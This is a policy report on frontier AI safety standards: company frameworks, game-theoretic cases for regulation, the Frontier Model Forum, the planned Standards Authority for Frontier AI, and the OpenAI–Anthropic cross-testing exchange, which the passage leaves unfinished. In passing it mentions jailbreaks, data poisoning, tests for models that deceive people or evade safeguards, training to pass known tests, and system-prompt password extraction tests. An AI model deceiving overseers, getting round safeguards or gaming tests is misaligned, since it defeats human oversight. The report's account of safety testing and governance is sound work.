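# Industry-wide AI safety standards and cross-company testing, and how they become voluntary international agreements or regulatory baselines

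## Shared standards, joint testing and the routes from promise to rule

Frontier AI safety standards are shared expectations about how companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) should test them, protect them from theft and misuse, and decide whether to release them. They began as company policies. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and other developers, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote their own. These policies were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required. By 2026 three American states had passed laws that rely on company safety policies, according to the US policy group ARI, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for a federal law. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needs to slow down, but according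 to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting that into practice is harder. It is not obvious why fierce competitors would ask for rules, or how one company's promise could come to bind the others.

### Standards, tests, audits and company frameworks

A safety standard sets out what a developer must do, or what a model must not be able to do, before others accept the model as safe enough. It applies to more than one company, and no company can change it alone. A test is a measurement, such as asking a model for help with the steps of making a pathogen and comparing its answers with an expert's. Somebody still has to decide what score is too high for the company to release the model. The same is true of cross-company testing, in which one developer tests a rival's model or several developers put their models through one shared test. The scores can be compared, but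 they can't settle whether a model is safe enough without an agreed limit.

An audit is broader than a test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computation went into training a model, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or a company. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims so that outsiders can trust that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust, and they place the best current practice on the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. Some of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so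 their enthusiasm should be treated with slight caution. Still, it is hard to dispute their point that an auditor with no outside standard can only hold a company to the law and the company's own policy.

That policy is the safety framework, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of capability thresholds, the levels at which extra safeguards are supposed to apply. One threshold is a model that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to keep filtering out dangerous requests, controlling who gets exemptions from the filters, and trying to break its own safeguards. Next to this plan, the table recommends that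 every frontier developer make a strong argument that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic commits to its own plan but says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is far from an industry standard, because Anthropic can change it on its own. The changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The changes were substantive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, some of what is now advice to the whole industry was previously a unilateral commitment by Anthropic.

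### Why a company might want a binding rule

Drug makers also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't cut safety to get there first, because regulators, lawsuits and customers penalize them for failures. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that these pressures are weaker for AI, since buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Competition makes this worse, because when one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and they all end up in roughly the same competitive position with riskier products.

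A small game with invented numbers shows the trap. Each of two companies is about to release a model and can either test it properly or ship it untested. The numbers represent everything the companies value, from profit to avoiding a disaster. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B tests | B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ships untested | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B tests, company A gets 3 points by testing and 4 by shipping untested. If B ships untested, A gets 1 point by testing and 2 by shipping untested. A therefore gains one point by skipping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship untested and get 2 points each, although both would have had 3 if both had tested. Exchanging promises does not change this, because each company would still gain a point by breaking its promise.

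Now suppose a regulator catches an untested release with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, which reduces the expected payoff from shipping untested by *pF*. Shipping untested is then worth 4 − *pF* against a rival that tests and 2 − *pF* against one that does not, while testing is still worth 3 and 1. Testing is the better choice in both cases when *pF* exceeds 1. The penalty must therefore be larger than 4 if the regulator catches one untested release in four, and larger than 20 if it catches one in twenty. With a penalty that large, both companies test, both get 3, and neither pays the fine. Each is one point better off than without the rule, so even a company that cares only about its own payoff can sincerely ask the government to impose it.

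Both quantities have counterparts in real proposals. Anthropic's June 2026 plan for a federal law included civil penalties that depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Such penalties grow with the company, and so roughly with what it stands to gain by cheating. To help detect cheating, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called it the key step for making commitments verifiable.

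The companies could in principle sign a contract with each other instead of going through a regulator, but competition law makes them nervous. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), many forms of safety cooperation would probably survive an antitrust case, but the uncertainty is enough to keep developers from engaging deeply with rivals. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. This gives companies a second reason to take their requests to a government.

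The table assumes that the trap exists, and it may not. Askell and her co-authors conceded that being first is sometimes worth little, in which case there is not much of a race. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, worked out when a trap appears in a richer model. Two developers race through many rounds towards a large prize. A careful developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one saves the cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, but loses everything with probability *r* if it wins. When the prize dwarfs the earnings along the way, there are three cases:

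- If *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), caution spreads through the population of developers, and they are better off for it.
- If *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, carelessness spreads, and the developers as a group are better off for that too.
- Between those two values the group would gain from caution, but carelessness spreads anyway.

If careless developers move one and a half times as fast as careful ones, the trap covers disaster risks from about 33% to about 78%. These figures are properties of the model and don't estimate the actual odds. At risks below the trap, penalizing every careless developer does harm, and regulators seldom know the risk well enough to penalize carelessness only where that would help. Han and colleagues tested a pledge as a remedy. Developers choose whether to promise caution, and only those who break that promise are punished, by being slowed down. In the simulations, this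 produced more safety inside the trap than punishment alone, without hindering low-risk innovation. However, a disaster in the model wipes out the winner's prize and hurts nobody else, so some gambles that the public would never accept will look good for the group.

The two companies face a harder problem if the rule does not bind a third company, perhaps because it is in another country. Askell and colleagues noted that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict national law may just move the work abroad. In a three-company version of the game, a company loses 2 points when all its rivals ship untested, as before, and 1 point when half of them do. With no rule, all three ship untested and get 2 each. If a rule binds only A and B, and *pF* is above 1, A and B test and C does not. A and B then get 3 − 1 = 2 each, the same as before, and C gets 4. The public has two tested models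 instead of none, but the companies that asked for the rule have gained nothing, and any further loss, such as customers leaving for C's earlier release, makes them worse off than with no rule. If the rule also binds C, all three get 3.

Companies have written this worry into their policies. Anthropic justified its retreat from unconditional commitments by citing a "collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones paused while others continued. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards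 at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

### The less flattering explanation

Economists have long offered another explanation for why companies ask for rules. George Stigler held that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this idea, known as regulatory capture, to large technology companies, and argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make capture more likely. Rules can favor large companies simply because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs less on them than on small ones. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) raised this concern when the heads of Google and OpenAI called for more regulation, and cited analysts who believe that the European Union's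 data protection law had already helped the biggest firms in the same way.

The two explanations can both be true of the same company, and press releases don't reliably reveal motives, but the explanations predict different behaviour. A company that wants to escape the competitive trap should want rules to cover every rival that could pressure it, and should not care about firms too small to do so. A company that wants protection from newcomers should prefer costs that fall on everyone. The published proposals fit the trap better. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside testing only for models above a threshold of computing power, and Anthropic wants whoever decides which developers must make a safety case to spare smaller ones needless work. But a threshold is weaker evidence than it looks, because the newcomer an established company most fears is the one about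 to cross it. Knowing what compliance costs as a share of revenue for firms just above the threshold would help distinguish the two explanations.

Lobbying over who carries the duties is stronger evidence of what companies want. A company caught in the trap would ask for duties on itself. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Google and Microsoft pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models rather than the models' providers, which is hard to reconcile with wanting binding rules.

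Timing is a third kind of evidence. Support that appears when a company takes the lead and fades when it falls behind looks like self-protection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Amodei was already recommending regulation to the US Senate in July 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went beyond testing and also proposed speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. Karpf's suspicion has more force against speed limits than against testing, because limiting the rate of progress may help keep the leader in front, while a duty to test leaves a follower free to overtake.

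How small firms fare after a law takes effect is poor evidence of motive, although people often cite it. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that approval systems can favour large, established producers even without lobbying, because frequent applicants tend to get through faster and small firms may be unable to afford the process. It also describes this burden as easy to relieve. If large companies argued against relief and the government failed to provide it, that would be some evidence of motive. Who writes the standard matters too. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that any federal law must, at a minimum, not let developers set safety standards alone.

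### From promise to rule

The least demanding route is for governments to restate a company promise in a joint text. This produces a voluntary international agreement, which several governments endorse, sometimes with companies, but which creates no legal obligation. It brings in more companies and makes backing out more embarrassing. The penalty for breaking the promise is a loss of reputation, and detection depends on journalists and researchers. Such an agreement can still matter later. Brundage and colleagues call early norms about access, testing and disclosure "soft law" and think they shape what formal oversight can realistically demand.

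A law can also let companies show compliance by keeping a voluntary promise. Legislators set a general duty, such as keeping serious risks low, and leave the detail to a code of practice that companies may sign and follow to meet it. Companies can usually show compliance in other ways, but following the code is easier, so the voluntary code comes close to being a regulatory baseline, the minimum that every company under the law must meet. The European Union also has harmonised standards, which are technical standards that give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

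Alternatively, a statute can require each company to publish its own safety framework and follow it. Amodei lists three state laws that Anthropic supported on transparency grounds: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Where such a law punishes a company for breaking its published commitments, it resembles the pledge in Han's model, except that a large developer cannot decline to pledge. Its weakness is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little. Anthropic's move from commitments to recommendations shows that a company can also weaken its promises for reasons it considers respectable.

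A company can use the same document for both of these legal routes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws. Because a company would rather write one document than two, two governments may get something like a common rule without ever negotiating one.

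Courts and public buyers can apply a standard without any new statute. After an accident, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look to a widely used standard. What counts as reasonable care is still unsettled for frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let companies show it in advance. Liability is limited in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. These requirements are easier to enforce, because an agency can ask for the audit report before it signs the contract and does not have to detect violations, but they only affect companies that want the agency's business.

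The last route runs through trade law and starts in the formal standards bodies. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards together. Their main text on AI so far is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001. The AI subcommittee of their joint committee for information technology wrote it, and the American National Standards Institute, the US member of ISO, runs the joint committee's secretariat, according to PHCPPros' *New Standard Now Available for Purchase via ANSI Webstore*. It has since become a European standard, with a Slovenian edition in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026).

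ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations. ISO says it sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an "AI management system", and that it suits any body that develops, provides or uses AI products or services. A hospital that buys a scheduling tool can follow it, and so can the developer of a frontier model. Because the standard is so broad, following it shows little about frontier risk. A company can have an orderly process for handling risks and still release a model that helps people make weapons, because a management system standard does not set a limit on that ability. The capability thresholds in company frameworks are drafted much more crudely, but they at least address where that limit should be.

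Trade law could give more legal weight to international AI standards that are otherwise voluntary. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist or are nearly complete. Governments may depart from a standard if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) examines the agreement as a way to keep national AI rules from diverging.

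The WTO's committee on technical barriers applies six principles to decide what counts as an international standard: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries (Locks 2023). ISO has a good claim to meet them. A handful of American AI companies that drafted a standard among themselves would struggle to meet the principles of openness and consensus, however good the draft.

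The agreement also may not apply to frontier AI, because it covers trade in products. *Industry 4.0*, a study of the agreement and modern manufacturing, cites autonomous vehicles and aircraft among the technologies whose technical standards governments already report to the WTO. But AI also underlies many services, from customer service chatbots to business software, as *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* observes, and services have their own treaty. Soprana, in a thesis on AI and the WTO, found some uncertainty about whether the services rules, which governments negotiated in the early 1990s, apply to AI either. A frontier model that customers use over the internet looks much more like a service than a product, so Article 2.4 might give little force to a standard for testing one, even if ISO published it.

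## Industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Frontier developers have started working together without waiting for ISO or a legislature. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director described it to a congressional subcommittee as an industry-supported non-profit that works on large-scale risks to public safety and security (Meserole, 2026). In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA is supposed to hold companies to common standards, which is much harder than the Forum's work of helping companies that already want to cooperate. Its planners have already lost the government backing they were counting on.

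### What the Forum does

Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output is technical reports. The Forum has workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. In early 2025 it published briefs on thresholds for safety frameworks and on how to report the results of biological safety tests. Such reports help companies describe similar risks in similar terms, but members do not have to adopt their recommendations.

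The Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- attempts to steal models or tamper with them
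- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction

Companies have an obvious reason to agree to this. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on rival models too, so the company that finds it can help the others avoid an attack while giving up little, and can expect the same help later. The Forum had already tried this informally by alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

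In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies. But the update gives no count of warnings and names no model that a company fixed because of one, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information or how urgent it is. In an issue brief three months later, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing.

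The Forum does not license models, inspect its members or fine them. Members can share jailbreaks without such enforcement, because they all gain and none has to give up much. Enforcement matters much more when a company's finished model fails a safety test and a rival is about to release one. The company then faces the dilemma from the two-company game, and the Forum has no penalty *F* to change the payoffs. Anthropic, a member, still turned some of its own commitments into recommendations in February 2026.

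### From a public regulator to a private one

The idea for a stronger body gained support after a chaotic June in 2026. The US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab DeepMind, told Axios the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

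On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means it is run by or for an industry, sets rules for its members, and may examine and punish them.

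Under the proposed system, a model that scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not anyone could download it. Its developer would voluntarily give the body access up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States.

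Hassabis expected the body to consult the developers on its early tests. Later it should write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can, deliberately or not, train its model to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money for scarce experts and a lot of computing power. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

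The other heads of frontier companies wanted something similar but disagreed about who should be in charge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block releases from the first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Altman nevertheless called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", as did Elon Musk. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has generally opposed technology regulation, but he also approved of the plan and thought it better than direct government regulation. His endorsement helped the plan politically, but it is also a reason to ask how strict the body would be.

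Bloomberg reported that within days the White House was considering such a body under the SEC, a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were still unclear. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

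Accounts differ slightly on why the draft failed. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributed the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both may be right, since company heads had influenced officials before. Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks persuaded the White House in May to shelve a different order, which would have created some oversight of powerful new models.

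After the July plan stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, 李 reported. The three were already talking, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* says their discussions began before Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. None of them appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026.

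### What SAFA would do

Under the plans 李 describes, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. This last task could be the most useful. A promise to maintain strong cybersecurity, for example, means little until somebody specifies which attackers the defences must withstand and what evidence would show that they can.

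Auditors certified by SAFA could also check companies against its standards, which would fill the gap that Brundage and colleagues pointed out. But under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies have already agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Unless SAFA opens very soon, those companies will choose their auditors before it has certified any.

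The planners have not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but 李 reported that some members of the planning group doubt it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. A well-funded private laboratory might do the tests better, but it would be testing the products of the companies that pay for it.

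Direct testing would also create a security problem. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that a body with early access to every frontier company's models would become one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. Some of its findings would also be sensitive, because a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues want rules for classified findings in place before the first one is made, and a small group of security-cleared officials to pass on intelligence about threats. A body outside government would have to negotiate that arrangement, while Hassabis's version would have involved federal agencies from the start.

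Membership is also undecided. The planners do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, but a model that became capable enough could come under the standards later. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding when a model is capable enough. Stan reported in September that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

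### What FINRA and the nuclear industry have that SAFA lacks

SAFA's planners have borrowed FINRA's structure. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by member fees, that writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses securities professionals. Federal law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the American public to be a member. Without that requirement, brokers could decline to join, and much of FINRA's work would have little effect.

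FINRA examines each member firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can demand records and testimony, bar brokers who refuse to cooperate from working in the industry, and fine, suspend or expel members. The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. Firms can then appeal to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private regulator with serious powers therefore needs a public regulator above it for legal as well as political reasons.

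According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with a law that expressly lets it delegate powers to self-regulators, though this overlooks at least the futures markets, where another federal agency supervises a similar body. In both cases the powers come from a statute, which suggests that an agreement among AI companies could not give SAFA the powers that FINRA has, and an executive order probably could not either.

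FINRA's history offers some support for Hassabis's idea of starting with volunteers, because it shows that a voluntary body can become mandatory. Its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began under a 1938 law that did not require brokers to join but let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which made staying out expensive. Congress did not make membership of a self-regulator compulsory for practically all brokers until 1983. The association had a statute, a supervisor and a financial incentive for brokers to join from the beginning, yet the move to compulsory membership still took 45 years.

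FINRA has many critics despite its powers. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who considers the fines too low and says that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. In the terms of the earlier game, *pF* is too small. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, found that FINRA labeled no firms as restricted in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although SLCG counted at least 13 candidates from public records. That count deserves some caution because SLCG's clients have an interest in finding bad brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

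The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant observing work, then grades the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which encourages candour, but the utilities' chief executives hear the grades together. A poor grade also raises a plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. Utilities accept this because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

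Peer pressure has limits, as the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board bluntly that its management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. The company was much more willing to listen to INPO after the shutdown.

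| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Almost all US brokers, by law | All US nuclear operators, in practice | Volunteers at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Access | Can demand records and testimony | Peer teams visit every plant | Up to 30 days with a model before release | Undecided |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor grade, dearer insurance, pressure from peers | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
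| Role of government | SEC supervises it | A separate regulator can close plants | Federal oversight | None |

SAFA would differ from INPO in two further ways. First, most utilities were local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by showing each other how their plants worked. AI companies compete for customers and researchers, and a visiting expert from a rival would learn things worth a lot of money. Second, nuclear inspectors could draw on a mature engineering discipline, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A certificate may no longer apply once the developer changes the model, so they propose certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single set of scores.

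That is sensible, but it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, so SAFA would also need limits on what models may do, even if those limits are provisional.

### What competitors may agree on

Losing the government's backing also weakens SAFA's legal position. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Companies can agree on a common way to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, because buyers gain from comparable results and every company remains free to build what it likes. They can also warn each other about jailbreaks, but discussing prices or release dates is much riskier.

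The Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly covers information that its members can share with little risk. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they would share, and it stresses that the scope is narrow. Of the three categories, dangerous abilities are probably the riskiest to share, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also tells them something about its next product.

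A joint slowdown would be far harder to defend. Competitors that agree to release fewer or weaker products are restricting output, and good intentions may not be a legal defence. In 1978 a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to bid against each other on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is too dangerous. The ruling creates a legal risk for AI companies that agree to delay their models on safety grounds, even if the danger is real, but not for a company that decides alone to delay its own.

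Enforcing a standard through business partners is risky as well. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue an association that had refused its product a seal of approval and whose member gas companies would not supply gas for unapproved burners. A modern equivalent would be an agreement among cloud providers to run only models that SAFA had approved. Such an agreement is plausible because Google is both a frontier developer and a large cloud provider.

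Who takes part in writing a standard also matters. In another case, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic rival, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to their conduct. Congress later reduced the damages that standards organisations face, provided that they notify the authorities and use open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal, but this does not protect the companies taking part. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join consensus-based work on managing frontier AI risks. This more open process will probably move more slowly than three companies working alone, but the resulting standard would be easier to defend in court and before the WTO.

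Antitrust law gives competitors more room to act together when the government is involved. They may jointly lobby for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Courts also give some leeway to self-regulators whose decisions a federal agency reviews under a statute. Hassabis suggested that his standards body, which he wanted under federal oversight, might coordinate a slowdown. If SAFA tried to coordinate one without that oversight, it would be relying on the same argument that the engineers lost with.

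### The critics and the founders

Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, both criticised industry self-regulation in September 2026, according to Stan, with Gates saying it is not enough for AI. The founders mostly agree. Amodei wants an agency that can block releases, Hassabis eventually wants mandatory tests, and the three companies turned to a private body only when the public version stalled. The main disagreement is about whether a private body would lead to a law sooner or make one easier to delay.

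There is some evidence for each view. The White House asked the companies to agree first, so an agreement would remove one excuse for doing nothing. But 李 cites a person who had worked with the Forum and thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to respond to public worry without solving the problem. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but called for a clear plan to make the system mandatory, with independent audits. Hassabis's condition that the tests must first prove effective is not such a plan, because he does not say who would decide whether they are effective or by when.

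Funding is a harder problem. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, with seats for government, industry and open-source developers. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough. FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry governors, but worries remain that the public members can acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that neutral money pay for writing the standards, industry money pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions run the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This design is better than relying on the board alone,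 but it needs a donor or government willing to pay for the standards, and SAFA has neither so far.

Smaller and more open developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the rules, The Straits Times reported. Hassabis's proposal would exempt every model below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities the costs of testing. It would not resolve Gomez's objection, because a developer that later crossed the threshold would face tests that its established rivals had helped to write. Hassabis also expects developers to help fix critical weaknesses after release, which would be difficult for open models because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

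Leaving those developers out also has drawbacks. Kahn reported in July 2026 that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If SAFA's members delay a release and Moonshot or Meta does not, the members are like companies A and B in the three-player game, bound by a rule that company C can ignore. A SAFA limited to its three founders would also do nothing about open models beyond any government's control, which Hassabis told Axios could have dangerous abilities within 18 months.

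Meta and Nvidia object to more than SAFA's membership rules. Zuckerberg and Huang have both questioned the need for new AI regulation, and Huang said that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times. Huang has an obvious interest, because a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Zuckerberg's position is harder to read. Meta belongs to the Forum, and both Meta and Nvidia are among the six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors. Neither seems to object to outside scrutiny when it is voluntary, but both have resisted a regulator that could eventually keep a model off the market.

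## Testing across companies: the OpenAI and Anthropic exchange and shared benchmarks

SAFA's planners have not decided who would test the models. Competitors can test each other's models without any new institution, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. The companies found real problems, but the test scores are a poor guide to which company's models are safer.

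### How the exchange worked

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results next to those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, while the two GPT models answer directly. The Claude models can do either, and OpenAI usually left reasoning on.

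All six models were already on the market. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public application programming interface (API), which paying developers use to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply to the models alone, and customers using the finished products would have had more protection.

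Some of OpenAI's tests checked which instructions a model follows when they conflict. A business that builds on a model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that should take priority over what users ask. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In another, users pressed the model over several messages to break the system prompt's instructions. The Claude models did best, and o3 was slightly behind.

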